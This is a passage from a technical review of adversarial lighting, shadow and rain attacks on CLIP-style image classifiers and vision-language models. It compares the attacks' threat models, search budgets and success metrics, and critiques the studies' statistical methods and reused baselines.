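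For the physical tests, Zhao and colleagues filmed everyday objects from the COCO categories with a phone on a tripod. They used frames of the clean video to search for a triangle that would fool the classifier, cast it on the scene with a flashlight, and filmed again for five to seven seconds. They measured success as the share of frames the classifier got wrong.

The models ranked differently in the digital and camera tests. In the digital tests, OpenAI's CLIP lost the most accuracy, falling from 93% to 11%, while EVA-CLIP held up best. In the camera tests, EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP misclassified a larger share of frames than OpenAI's CLIP did. Maps of the image regions that influenced each model's answer fit the camera results. The light shifted these regions away from the object for EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP but hardly moved them for OpenAI's CLIP.

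These results need not conflict, because the two tests measure different things. The physical test started from triangles that had already fooled the model in software, so its rates show how often a digital success survives real light:

physical success = digital success × share of successes that survive

In the digital test, the attack caused OpenAI's CLIP to misclassify about 88% of the objects it had first classified correctly, and EVA-CLIP about 63%. As a hypothetical example, if 50% of the successful attacks on CLIP and 70% of those on EVA-CLIP also worked under real light, the attack would fool each model on about 44% of the objects it had first classified correctly.

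Whether the attack still works when projected probably depends on how clearly the digital image is misclassified. MSLA, like RFLA, stops at the first wrong answer, so its triangles may leave the wrong label scoring only slightly higher than the correct one. A small error in the projected colour or position could then restore the correct label. Zhong and colleagues reduced this risk in their shadow tests with a second search that strengthened the wrong label.

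The physical evidence is also weak. Frames from a fixed camera pointed at a still object are nearly identical, so a six-second video is closer to one observation than to 180. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with selected frames from successful attacks, and they describe no control with a randomly placed triangle of light. The tests show that a flashlight can reproduce some of the digital errors, but they cannot establish which model is most robust to real light. They are also a reason not to treat the digital ranking as a measure of that robustness.

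MSLA's digital images also misled models that describe pictures and answer questions about them. GPT-4 judged that LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% of the questions correctly with clean pictures and 24% with attacked ones. This drop is less surprising because LLaVA-1.5 processes pictures with the same OpenAI image encoder that the search had attacked.

### The rainy-day attack

Attacks with simulated rain predate the 2026 work. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020) used a classifier's gradients to adjust the intensity, direction and brightness of rain streaks. *AdvRain* (2023) used random search to look for the most damaging positions for drops on a camera lens. Twenty simulated drops lowered the average accuracy of two conventional networks by more than 40 percentage points.

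Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, combined rain with lighting and attacked CLIP-style classifiers. The first stage blends a fixed layer of rain R over the whole photograph I:

I₁ = (1 − w)·I + w·R

This is the same blending formula as in RFLA and MSLA, applied to the whole picture. The search adjusts only the weight w, between 0.02 and 0.7. It tries to reduce the picture's similarity to the true label minus its similarity to the closest wrong label, with a penalty for large visible changes. The first stage alone fooled MetaCLIP on at most 12.7% of the images. Its main purpose is to bring the picture close to a wrong label before the second stage begins.

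The second stage adjusts the rain and the light together with CMA-ES, the method that ITA uses. Six settings control the rain: brightness, density, the length and width of the streaks, their direction, and their blur. The program draws the streaks at several sizes and adds the layers up. For the light, it builds a map L from Gaussian lamps, as ITA does, but multiplies the picture by it instead of passing it to a diffusion model:

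G = 0.5·L + 0.5, and I₂ = I_rain × G

Where no lamp reaches, L is 0 and pixels drop to half their original value. Where L is 1, they stay the same, and only above 1 do they get brighter. The lamps' main effect is therefore to keep some parts of the picture from darkening. If the program multiplies ordinary stored pixel values, which are not proportional to light, halving them corresponds to removing nearly 80% of the light.

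Multiplication fits the image model from the opening section, in which each pixel is reflectance times shading, so this part of the attack is clearly a change of light. It is less clear that the attack simulates rainy weather, because an overcast sky lights a scene evenly, while a few bright spots in a dark picture look more like street lamps or headlights on a wet night. Hu and colleagues report no test with real rain.

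Unlike MSLA, the search does not aim for the first wrong answer. Its loss reaches zero only when the wrong label leads the true one by a set margin δ:

loss = max(0, δ − (S_wrong − S_true))

where S_wrong is the similarity of the best wrong label and S_true that of the true one. Further penalties limit the change in the picture's structure, its average brightness and its brightest spots.

### Rain or light?

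Hu and colleagues removed one component at a time. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points.

| Version | OpenCLIP | MetaCLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without multi-scale raindrops | 12 | 17 | 13 | 20 |
| Without the light map | 36 | 45 | 31 | 27 |
| Full attack | 62 | 56 | 40 | 39 |

The raindrops contribute more to the attack than the light map does on every model. Removing the multi-scale raindrops weakens the attack by 19 to 50 points, while removing the light map weakens it by 9 to 26. The 26-point loss is on OpenCLIP, the smallest of the four models, which contradicts Hu and colleagues' own claim that the light map matters mainly for larger models.

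The first row probably does not isolate the effect of light, since the first stage's rain layer may still be in those pictures. If so, the light map alone would account for even less than 12 to 20 points. With ITA's lamps, redrawn by IC-Light, the same models lost 14 to 51 points. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues limited brightness more strictly and the two searches differ, but it is consistent with the suspicion that part of ITA's effect comes from IC-Light altering the objects.

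*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on why rain would be so harmful. It measures accuracy on pictures of 18 kinds of vehicle as grey shapes, either large connected blocks or scattered streaks and specks, cover from 0% to 100% of the picture. In one model, bars that covered about 80% of the picture lowered accuracy by 22 points, while streaks of simulated rain that covered the same share lowered it by 60. The model can still use the parts of the vehicle that bars leave visible, but scattered streaks damage every part at once.

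By this account, the rainy-day attack is largely an occlusion attack with some lighting added, because the streaks across the picture hide small parts of the object. A high score on it would be useful evidence about how a classifier handles bad weather, but not about how it handles changes in light alone.

### Is a half-opaque triangle lighting or occlusion?

MSLA's triangle is harder to categorise. A flashlight can cast something like it, which is a reason to call it light, but the blending formula doesn't change pixel values as light would. In a dim scene, white paint that reflects 80% of the light and black lettering that reflects 5% might both get half of full light. Their pixel values, taken here as proportional to light, would be 0.40 and 0.025.

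| Change | Paint | Lettering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.375 |
| Twice as much light | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| White patch, α = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

Real light makes the lettering stand out more, at least until the camera overexposes, whereas the patch makes it stand out half as much, as a sheet of translucent plastic in front of the sign would. A shiny surface falls in between because it reflects some of the lamp's light equally from the paint and the lettering, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

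The digital search may choose any colour, including black. A half-opaque black triangle halves every pixel value it covers, which reasonably simulates a shadow, but a flashlight cannot cast such a triangle.

Projector research uses more faithful formulas. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, describe the camera's picture g as

g = V·M(f) + b

where f is the projected pattern, M the projector's response to its input, V the effect of the surface on each colour at each point, and b the background light. The surface multiplies the pattern, whereas in MSLA's formula the patch covers the surface. In one of their demonstrations, a pattern that ignored these effects left the classifier's answer correct, and the same kind of attack succeeded once they had corrected for them.

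*SLAP* (2020), a projector attack on stop signs, shows how much the surface limits the colours a projector can produce. A sticker can be black or white, but most light projected onto the red part of the sign looks reddish. The researchers projected 27 colours onto the sign and trained a small network to predict the resulting colour on each colour of paint. Zhao and colleagues also measured the colour of their light with the camera, but they do not describe measuring it separately for each surface it would fall on. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) model the surface in more detail by reconstructing the lit object in three dimensions, with its material and the surrounding light, from pictures taken at 18 viewpoints.

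The best argument against calling the patch an occlusion is that people can still see what is under it. *RFLA* makes this point in its appendix to distinguish its attack from opaque stickers, and it applies even better to MSLA, whose shapes are smaller and have a lower α. Lost information is also a poor explanation for MSLA's results. Van Woerden's bars hid 80% of the picture and lowered accuracy by 22 points, while MSLA's triangle half-hides at most 5% and lowers accuracy by 62 to 82 points. The models and pictures differ, and MSLA searches for the most damaging position, but a gap this large suggests that the triangle does more than hide information.

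The patch may cause wrong labels by looking like an object. The label list includes "kite" and "umbrella", and a small, brightly coloured triangle resembles both. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, MetaCLIP labels a bed as a kite, and other models describe a swan as a kite and a tyre as a pink umbrella. These answers are wrong about the main object but could reasonably describe the patch. Counting the wrong labels, or repeating the test without "kite" and "umbrella", would show how common this is.

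The digital triangle is therefore best described as a translucent coloured overlay, while the flashlight version actually changes the lighting. Only the flashlight tests directly test robustness to lighting, and there are few of them. A digital test could come closer to a real lighting change by keeping MSLA's triangle and search but multiplying the pixels by the added light instead of blending in a colour.

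Accuracy on these 300 photographs can fall sharply with little change in light. In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) mainly bent the pictures as if they were printed on wrinkled cloth, with only mild changes in brightness, and still lowered the accuracy of the same four models by 32 to 54 points.

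## What each attack assumes about the attacker

All of these attacks try to make a classifier mislabel an image, but they give the attacker very different powers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that every proposed defence should come with a threat model, even when the work is unrelated to security, because without one, often no experiment could contradict the claim that a model is robust.

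The table compares the threat models of seven lighting attacks. A targeted error is a wrong label that the attacker picks in advance. "Any error" means the researchers counted every wrong answer as a success.

| Attack | Access to the model | Uses the true label | Control over the scene | Physical test | Could happen by chance | Targeted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Scores | Yes | An object that blocks one strong light | Five videos, moving camera | Yes | Not reliably |
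| Natural light | Scores | Yes | A spot of light on the sign | Four signs, day and night | Yes | Any error |
| RFLA | Scores | No, uses the model's first answer | A coloured shape of light | Six printed photographs | Rarely | 18–23% success, in software |
| ITA | Scores | Yes | Three lamps anywhere in the picture | None | Similar light, yes | Any error |
| LightD | Gradients | Yes, as text | Light over the whole picture | None | Unclear | Any error |
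| MSLA | Scores | Yes | A coloured triangle of light | Still objects, fixed camera | Rarely | Any error |
| Rainy-day | Scores | Yes | Rain and light over the whole picture | None | Similar weather, yes | Any error |

An attacker can easily learn the true label, since anyone standing in front of a stop sign can read it. Less obviously, the attacks also assume that the attacker knows the other labels. A CLIP-style classifier produces no scores until its operator supplies a list of labels, and ITA and MSLA both searched against a list of 80 COCO categories. (The rainy-day paper mentions the same 80 in one place but says in another that 30 categories were the labels.) An attacker who guesses the list wrongly is searching against a different classifier, and the resulting light may not fool the real one.

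### Scores and gradients

Six of the seven attacks need the model's confidence scores, which a car does not show to people at the roadside. A real attacker would have to extract the classifier from a car of the same type, or tune the light on a similar classifier and hope that the error carries over. The four CLIP models differ because their weights are public, so anyone can run them and compute scores or gradients. An attacker can use a score-based search on these models but is not limited to one.

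LightD needs gradients through both the target model and IC-Light, so it cannot directly attack a service that returns only answers. An attacker could still tune the light on a public model and try the result on the service. Gradients make the attack fast, because one gradient gives the slope for every value in the light image at once.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a model that is robust against an attacker with full access is also robust against one without it, but the reverse does not hold. A model that withstands ITA may therefore still fail under a gradient search over the same lamp settings.

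### Getting the light onto the object

An attacker can change any pixel of a stored picture, and nothing in it moves, but on a street the light has to reach the object and the camera may be approaching it. Zhong and colleagues prepared for this by scoring each shadow on random variations of the picture, and their camera moved towards the sign in all five videos. Hsiao and colleagues instead fine-tuned their generator on video of each sign, and they describe no test with an approaching camera.

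The physical tests in RFLA and MSLA were easier still. RFLA photographed prints from two metres away, and MSLA used a phone on a tripod. The shadow attack is therefore the only one of the seven with evidence that the error lasts as a camera approaches, and that evidence covers only speed limit signs.

Movement probably affects some of these attacks more than others. A shadow on a matte sign stays in the same place on the sign from every viewpoint, but a reflection on glossy paint shifts as the viewer moves. A triangle of light on a rounded or uneven object changes shape with the viewpoint, but MSLA's search uses a flat triangle drawn on a single picture.

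Real light also limits the choice of colour. RFLA's digital search can use 256³ colours, about 16.8 million. For the physical tests, the researchers restricted the search to colours they had measured, because the light from their coloured sheets did not match the sheets themselves. A success rate from the unrestricted search therefore applies to a stronger attacker than one who must use real light.

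Liu and colleagues tested ITA only on digital images, so their results describe a possible weakness more than a demonstrated attack. Someone who controlled every lamp in a room could not simply copy an ITA result. Each virtual lamp has a position in the picture but no depth, so it could correspond to any place along a line in the room. IC-Light then determines how the light falls on the objects. A physical test of ITA is feasible, since researchers testing ALA, the lightness attack, arranged real lamps until each scene resembled their attack image.

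A digital test can still be realistic if the attacker controls the file. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who illegally streams a boxing match and alters the video to evade an automatic copyright detector. The viewers want the attack to succeed, so they accept obvious changes. Someone could also relight a picture to evade a detector before uploading it. But people who evade such detectors already crop the video or film a television screen, which is much less work than redrawing a picture thousands of times with a diffusion model.

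### Any error or a particular one

Success rates usually count all errors equally, although their consequences differ. A car that misreads a speed limit of 25 as 35 could speed up, while one that misreads it as "signal ahead" might slow down. Carlini and colleagues give malware detection as an example where only one kind of error may matter, because the attacker gains nothing when a detector flags a harmless program.

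Any of these searches could aim for a chosen label by maximising that label's score, but adjusting only a few light settings may not be enough to reach it. An attacker can partly get around this by repeating an untargeted search from different random starts and keeping the most useful error. The shadow attack's second search, which strengthens the wrong label found by the first, would then make that error more stable. None of the published success rates measures this strategy.

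### Averages, ceilings and early stopping

The published search budgets range from about 91 queries to 500,000, but they measure different things.

| Attack | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, LISA | 91 queries | Average over successful searches, k = 0.43 |
| Shadow, GTSRB | 127 queries | Average over successful searches, k = 0.43 |
| Natural light | 120 queries | Budget the researchers chose |
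| ITA | 4,000 relit pictures | Ceiling: 20 candidates × 200 rounds |
| MSLA | 10,000 candidates | Ceiling: 50 candidates × 200 generations |
| RFLA | 500,000 candidates | Ceiling: 50 circles × 50 shapes × 200 rounds |

MSLA, the shadow attack and RFLA all stop at the classifier's first wrong answer. This saves queries without changing the success rate, because the attack has already succeeded by then. MSLA therefore uses all 10,000 candidates only when its search fails, and an easy picture may need no more than the first 50. Zhao and colleagues don't report an average number of queries, but MSLA may well use fewer than the shadow attack on many pictures.

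ITA stops when further improvement looks unlikely, which can end a search that would have succeeded later. The natural light attack probably used a separate search for each query budget, because its success rate dropped between 160 and 200 queries in two cases. The rate could not have dropped if the longer searches had continued the shorter ones and kept their successes.

The rainy-day attack uses CMA-ES, like ITA. Hu and colleagues found that its gains levelled off at about 15 candidates per round, close to ITA's 20, but the total number of candidates can't be calculated without the number of rounds.

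### Why more tries raise the success rate

A larger budget helps even a search that learns nothing. Suppose that each random lighting has a probability p of fooling the model on a given picture, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.01, the probability that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The next table applies the formula to three of the budgets above.

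| Chance per try | 120 tries | 4,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 98% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 63% |

Two researchers could test the same model on the same pictures with the same kind of light and report success rates of 11% and 98%, only because one allowed 120 tries and the other 4,000. Real searches learn from earlier tries, so they should usually need fewer tries than random guessing, but allowing more tries still raises their success rate.

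The formula also shows why averages over successful searches can mislead. If each try has a 1 in 100 chance of success, a search with no limit takes 100 tries on average. With a limit of 120 tries, about 30% of searches fail, and the successful ones take only 49 tries on average. The limit makes the search look faster because the average excludes searches that would have needed more than 120 tries.

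The chance p that a random lamp placement fools the model varies greatly between photographs. Randomly placed lamps made OpenCLIP misclassify about 27% of the photographs it had first classified correctly. If every photograph had that same chance on every try, ten independent tries would have fooled the model on 96% of them, but ITA's full search fooled it on only about 53%.

Part of the shortfall may come from how ITA ends. The last step of Liu and colleagues' published algorithm draws new lamp settings from the final distribution instead of returning the best settings found. If their program does the same, it can lose settings that it had already found to cause a misclassification. The penalty for changing the picture too much may also steer the search away from some lighting that would cause errors.

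### Estimating security risk

Researchers use these attacks to estimate the risk from real attackers and to look for weaknesses, whether or not an attacker would exploit them. Carlini and colleagues treat these as separate reasons for testing and say that the reason should determine the method.

A security estimate needs a believable attacker. In simple terms,

expected harm = number of attempts × share that work on site × harm from each success

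A digital success rate is relevant only to the middle factor, and it is probably too high because it ignores the difficulty of aiming the light and keeping the error stable. There may also be few attempts. Carlini and colleagues note that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, even though papers often use road signs as their example.

Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to give at least one well-motivated example for each set of rules they study as a security problem. They also warn that a study may be missing something important about the system's security if an attacker has an easier route that requires no labelling error. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it, which requires no model scores, search or sunlight. A lighting attack would need some advantage over the bag, such as leaving no trace.

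Gilmer and colleagues distinguish changes that people cannot detect even when they compare the image with the original from inputs that only need to look unsuspicious. A passer-by never sees the original photograph of a sign, so a small measured distance from that photograph does little to hide the attack. A security test should check whether people who see only the lit sign would find anything odd about it.

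### Probing for weaknesses

A weakness test assumes that the new light could really occur and that the object still deserves its original label. It does not require an attacker with a motive and a way to change the lighting at the scene. The tester usually owns the model and may use its gradients, and 4,000 redrawn pictures take only computing time. ITA's lack of a physical test therefore matters for a different reason here, because if IC-Light has altered the object, the error is weak evidence about the effect of lighting.

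Search is useful for this purpose because random testing usually misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while a directed search might find it quickly. If a powerful search finds nothing, they count that as strong evidence that chance events will not cause a failure either. In lighting tests, this evidence covers only the kinds of light included in the search. A model that resists every round spot of light could still fail under the stripes cast by a window blind.

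As with the spot of light on road signs, finding a failure does not show how often it would happen. A light that occurs once in a billion sightings is irrelevant to one driver, but a fleet of cars that reads 100 million signs a day would encounter it about every ten days. The papers on the seven attacks do not estimate how often harmful lights occur in ordinary scenes. The rainy-day attack is suited only to weakness testing, because nobody can control how rain falls around an object.

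Both uses require the search to adapt to any defence. Carlini and colleagues apply to machine learning the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They consider tests against attackers who ignore the defence to be of very limited value, whatever the test's purpose. By that standard, the threshold and edge maps used as defences against shadows have not yet passed a proper test.

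## What the attacks do to CLIP-style classifiers

Most comparative figures on lighting attacks against CLIP-style classifiers come from one test. Liu and colleagues designed it in 2025 for ITA, their virtual-lamp attack. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues used it for MSLA, the coloured-triangle attack, and Hu and colleagues used it for the rainy-day attack.

For the test, Liu and colleagues picked 300 COCO photographs that show the object clearly, ten for each of 30 categories such as bear, broccoli, bus and zebra. The classifier chooses among the names of all 80 COCO categories, so a random guess would be right about once in 80 tries.

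All four target models are CLIP variants. The B, L or G in a model's name stands for a base, large or giant image encoder, with very roughly 90 million, 300 million or 1 billion parameters. The number after the slash is the width in pixels of the square patches the encoder cuts the picture into. The models also differ in their training data. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model still labelled correctly.

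| Change to the photographs | OpenCLIP B/16 | MetaCLIP L/14 | EVA-CLIP G/14 | OpenAI CLIP L/14 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 | Liu and colleagues |
| Natural light attack | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 | Liu and colleagues |
| Shadow attack | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 | Liu and colleagues |
| Random relighting | 71 | 81 | 93 | 67 | Liu and colleagues |
| ITA | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 | Liu and colleagues |
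| Rainy-day attack | 35 | 42 | 58 | 54 | Hu and colleagues |
| MSLA | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 | Zhao and colleagues |

The natural light attack lowered the models' accuracy by 0 to 3 points, the shadow attack by 3 to 16, ITA by 14 to 51, the rainy-day attack by 39 to 62 and MSLA by 62 to 82. The attacks' search budgets differ greatly, so these figures can't be used to rank the kinds of light by how much they reduce accuracy.

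### One measurement in several papers

Both 2026 papers include rows for the natural light attack, the shadow attack and ITA, and all twelve accuracies match the 2025 figures to the percentage point. The agreement looks like confirmation, but the 2026 teams almost certainly copied the numbers. All three attacks involve random choices, so a fresh run on 300 photographs would probably have changed at least a few of the results. (The clean row would match in any case, because a fixed model gives fixed answers to unaltered pictures.)

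The papers' tables on image captions make copying even more likely, because they share arithmetic errors. Liu and colleagues list a fall from 74.96 to 62.01 as 11.88 points instead of 12.95. Zhao and colleagues list a fall from 78.60 to 77.00 as 1.63 points instead of 1.60. A third paper from 2026, by Hu and colleagues on their wrinkled-cloth attack, contains both incorrect figures.

The shadow attack's 84% on OpenCLIP appears in four papers, but it comes from one measurement by the 2025 team. Reusing published baselines is common and saves a lot of computing, especially for ITA. However, if the 2025 team set up the shadow attack badly, all four papers contain the error.

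Who made each measurement also matters. The figures for ITA, MSLA and the rainy-day attack come from the attacks' own designers, who had an incentive to tune them well. Those for the shadow and natural light attacks come from a team presenting a rival method. Three researchers worked on both 2026 papers, so the two papers aren't fully independent of each other.

### Three ways to count a success

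Liu and colleagues give ITA's success rate on OpenCLIP as 54%, but their table lists a drop of 51 points. Both describe the same result. Of 300 photographs, the model labelled 291 correctly in the original light (97%) and 138 under attack (46%), which gives three possible figures:

error rate under attack = (300 − 138) / 300 = 54%

accuracy drop = (291 − 138) / 300 = 51 points

share of correct answers lost = (291 − 138) / 291 = 52.6%

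The 54% figure includes nine photographs that the model misclassified before the attack. The 52.6% figure excludes them, so it best describes the attack's effect, but it is a minimum because it assumes all nine stayed wrong. If the new light corrected some of them, the attack must have caused more than 153 new errors to produce the same total. The most it can have caused is 162, or 55.7% of the photographs the model originally classified correctly.

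The papers define success rate differently. Zhao and colleagues report MSLA's 82-point drop in accuracy on OpenAI's CLIP as an 82% success rate. The rate would be 89% under the 2025 definition, or 88.2% as the share of correct answers lost. In their tests of the rainy-day attack's settings, Hu and colleagues report a top success rate of 57.7% on MetaCLIP (173 of 300 photographs). They probably counted every error, since the remaining accuracy was 42%. For the wrinkle attack, Hu and colleagues define success rate as the share of photographs whose predicted label changes.

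Models can rank differently depending on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of correct answers. The rainy-day attack lowered accuracy by 40 points for EVA-CLIP and 39 for OpenAI's CLIP, but OpenAI's model lost a larger share of its correct answers (41.9%, compared with 40.8%) because it started from a lower accuracy, 93%.

### How precise are the percentages?

That reversal rests on a few photographs, too few to say which model is more robust. For an accuracy p measured on 300 randomly chosen photographs, the standard error is

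√(p × (1 − p) / 300)

The standard error of ITA's 46% on OpenCLIP is 2.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side, runs from roughly 40% to 52%.

Some differences between attacks are therefore too small to interpret. OpenAI's CLIP was 51% accurate under ITA and 54% accurate under the rainy-day attack. Hu and colleagues suggest that this model resists local structural changes better, but chance could easily produce a three-point gap. MSLA's six-point lead over the rainy-day attack on OpenCLIP is also uncertain. On the other three models, MSLA leads by 19 to 43 points, far more than chance would explain. All the teams used the same photographs, so comparing results photograph by photograph would be more precise, but the papers report only totals.

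Because the percentages are rounded, the smallest losses are uncertain. The natural light attack lowered accuracy from 98% to 97% on two of the models, which could mean a difference of one to five photographs.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives. Attacks on ten photographs of zebras may succeed or fail together, and a second run of a random search would give slightly different results. The researchers also chose the photographs for clarity rather than at random, and a classifier might be easier to fool with a photograph of a zebra half hidden behind a tree.

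### Why the sign attacks barely affect CLIP

Both attacks fooled CLIP far less often than they had fooled small networks on road signs, where the shadow attack succeeded 90% to 98% of the time and the natural light attack 61% to 99%. Different definitions of success don't explain the gap. Even when every error counts, as in the original shadow tests, the shadow attack succeeded on only 5% to 21% of the COCO photographs and the natural light attack on 3% to 7%.

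The photographs and labels changed along with the target model, although Liu and colleagues write that they kept each attack's original setup and replaced only the model. Both attacks were designed around road signs. Several explanations are plausible, but the first four below are guesses that nobody has tested separately.

The natural light attack's original generator was trained only on traffic signs, and Liu and colleagues do not mention training a new one. If they used the original, the light it produced on other objects may have been faint or strange. This could explain much of the natural light attack's weakness, but it can't explain the shadow attack's weakness, because the shadow formula needs no training.

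The shadow attack darkens only pixels inside the object's outline. In a cropped photograph of a sign, the sign fills most of the picture, so a shadow can easily cross the digits. In a COCO photograph, the object may be small, and the model can still use the object's surroundings, such as the bedroom around a bed. COCO includes object outlines, but Liu and colleagues do not say whether they used them.

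The sign pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, while a typical COCO photograph is 640 by 480. A spot with a radius of 10 pixels, the size used in one of the natural-light demonstrations, would cover only 0.1% of such a photograph. The larger image also increases the number of possible shadow triangles from about 178 million to about 4.8 quadrillion. This increase matters less than it seems to, because neighbouring triangles have nearly the same effect.

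Speed limit signs for 25 and 35 differ by a single digit, and several of the errors that Zhong and colleagues filmed were confusions between signs this similar. A shadow has to change an image much more to make a classifier mistake a bear for broccoli. The COCO list has 80 labels, compared with 16 or 43 for traffic signs, but few of the wrong labels resemble the right one. Cow and sheep are an exception, and counting errors by category would show whether shadows mainly cause confusions like that.

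**The model.** Two studies by largely the same team provide some evidence on this. In their August 2026 tests, MohajerAnsari and colleagues included a sign-trained ViT-B/16, which has the same basic design as OpenCLIP's image encoder. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six vision-language models on German signs. These models combine an image encoder with a language model. The table compares their losses with OpenCLIP's, in percentage points.

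| Classifier | Pictures | Loss under shadow | Loss under natural light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on signs | American signs | 39 | 56 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on signs | German signs | 31 | 28 |
| ViT-small, trained on signs | German signs | 73 | – |
| Six vision-language models, fine-tuned on signs | German signs | 9–16 | – |
| OpenCLIP B/16, zero-shot | COCO photographs | 13 | 3 |

The sign-trained ViT-B/16 lost far more than OpenCLIP, even though the altered signs had been tuned to fool older networks, while the searches on COCO targeted OpenCLIP directly. The gap must come from the training, the pictures, the labels or the way the team adapted the attacks, not from the encoder's design.

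Pretraining on huge collections of images and text may protect a model from shadow attacks, even on road signs. On shadowed signs, the vision-language models lost about as much accuracy as the CLIP variants did on COCO, while ViT-small fell from 96% to 23%. The protection is smaller than the figure in the paper's abstract suggests, because that average loss of under 8% also covers lane keeping and vehicle detection. The average loss on signs alone is 12.7 points.

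The comparison is weakened because MohajerAnsari and colleagues do not say which network they used to choose the shadows. If they used ViT-small, it was the only model tested on shadows designed for it.

It would also be hard to repeat the COCO test on signs without fine-tuning, because the six models then recognised only 1% to 31% of the unaltered signs, leaving few correct classifications for an attack to change. A better experiment would run the same shadow search directly on two more classifiers, a CLIP model fine-tuned on signs and a conventional network trained on COCO. Comparing all the combinations would separate the effect of the model from that of the pictures.

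MSLA's results are another reason not to read the shadow row as proof of robustness. MSLA can make its half-opaque triangle black, which would lower the lightness of a white surface from 100 to about 53. That is a paler shadow than the shadow attack's usual 43, so MSLA can produce many triangles that resemble shadows. Yet OpenCLIP lost 68 points under MSLA and only 13 under the shadow attack. MSLA's bright colours may explain the difference, or the shadow search may have worked poorly on COCO. Running MSLA with only black would help to show which explanation is right.

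### Are larger models more robust?

Liu and colleagues suggest that models with more parameters may be slightly more resilient. Their ITA results fit this. The base model lost 51 points, the two large models lost 34 and 42, and the giant model lost 14.

Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy under MSLA. The base model lost 68 percentage points, the two large models lost 75 and 82, and the giant model lost 62. OpenAI's large CLIP had only 11% accuracy left, compared with 29% for the base model. That gap is more than five standard errors, so the choice of photographs is very unlikely to explain it.

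EVA-CLIP, the giant model, had the highest accuracy or tied for it in every row of the main table. But it was the only giant model tested, and it had its own training method and data, so its results could reflect either its size or its training.

The two large models have the same encoder design and similar sizes, so their results show how much training can matter. OpenAI's CLIP lost 17 points less than MetaCLIP under the rainy-day attack, but 8 points more under ITA and 7 points more under MSLA. A proper test of size would use models that share their training data and method. The OpenCLIP project has published suitable models in several sizes, trained on the same data.

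### From wrong labels to wrong captions and answers

All three teams also tested their altered photographs on models that write captions and answer questions. Four of these models received photographs tuned to fool OpenAI's CLIP, and the other two received photographs tuned to fool EVA-CLIP. Researchers call tuning a picture on one model and using it on another a transfer attack.

The transfer was fairly easy, however, because the teams had tuned the photographs for each target model on the kind of image encoder that model uses. The results show that errors in the encoder carry over to captions and answers, but not that the same light would mislead a model with a different encoder. The six models also date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

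A language model graded the captions. Liu and colleagues converted its grades to percentages, and the table gives the average for each model.

| Captioning model | Clean | Natural light | Shadow | ITA | Rainy day | MSLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 63.7 | 56.1 | 56.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 71.2 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 56.3 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 53.9 | 46.1 | 41.7 |
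| BLIP-2, CLIP encoder | 75.1 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 60.9 | 51.8 | 53.9 |
| BLIP-2, EVA encoder | 75.0 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| InstructBLIP, EVA encoder | 76.5 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 63.2 | 42.9 | 59.4 |

These percentages are marks from a grader, not shares of correct captions. Hu and colleagues print the grader's instructions, which ask for three marks out of ten, for describing the right objects, sounding confident and agreeing overall with human captions. A confident caption that is completely wrong could therefore get 10 of the 30 points, or 33%. OpenFlamingo's 41.7% under MSLA is not far above that. The grader also takes marks off for words such as "maybe", so a model that correctly signals its uncertainty about a strange picture gets a lower score.

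Zhao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues graded the captions with GPT-4, while Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o. The rainy-day attack produced lower caption scores than MSLA on five of the six models, though by only 0.1 points on LLaVA-1.5. Some of this advantage may come from a stricter grader. Regrading all the captions with one model would show whether it does, without any new attacks.

For questions, the grader marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with ten human answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

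| Answering model | Clean | Natural light | Shadow | ITA | Rainy day | MSLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 68 | 67 | 48 | 38 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 63 | 64 | 43 | 37 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 45 | 39 | 44 | 19 | 14 | 3 |
| BLIP-2, CLIP encoder | 63 | 58 | 50 | 38 | 30 | 6 |
| BLIP-2, EVA encoder | 54 | 53 | 54 | 33 | 22 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP, EVA encoder | 68 | 64 | 62 | 44 | 38 | 15 |

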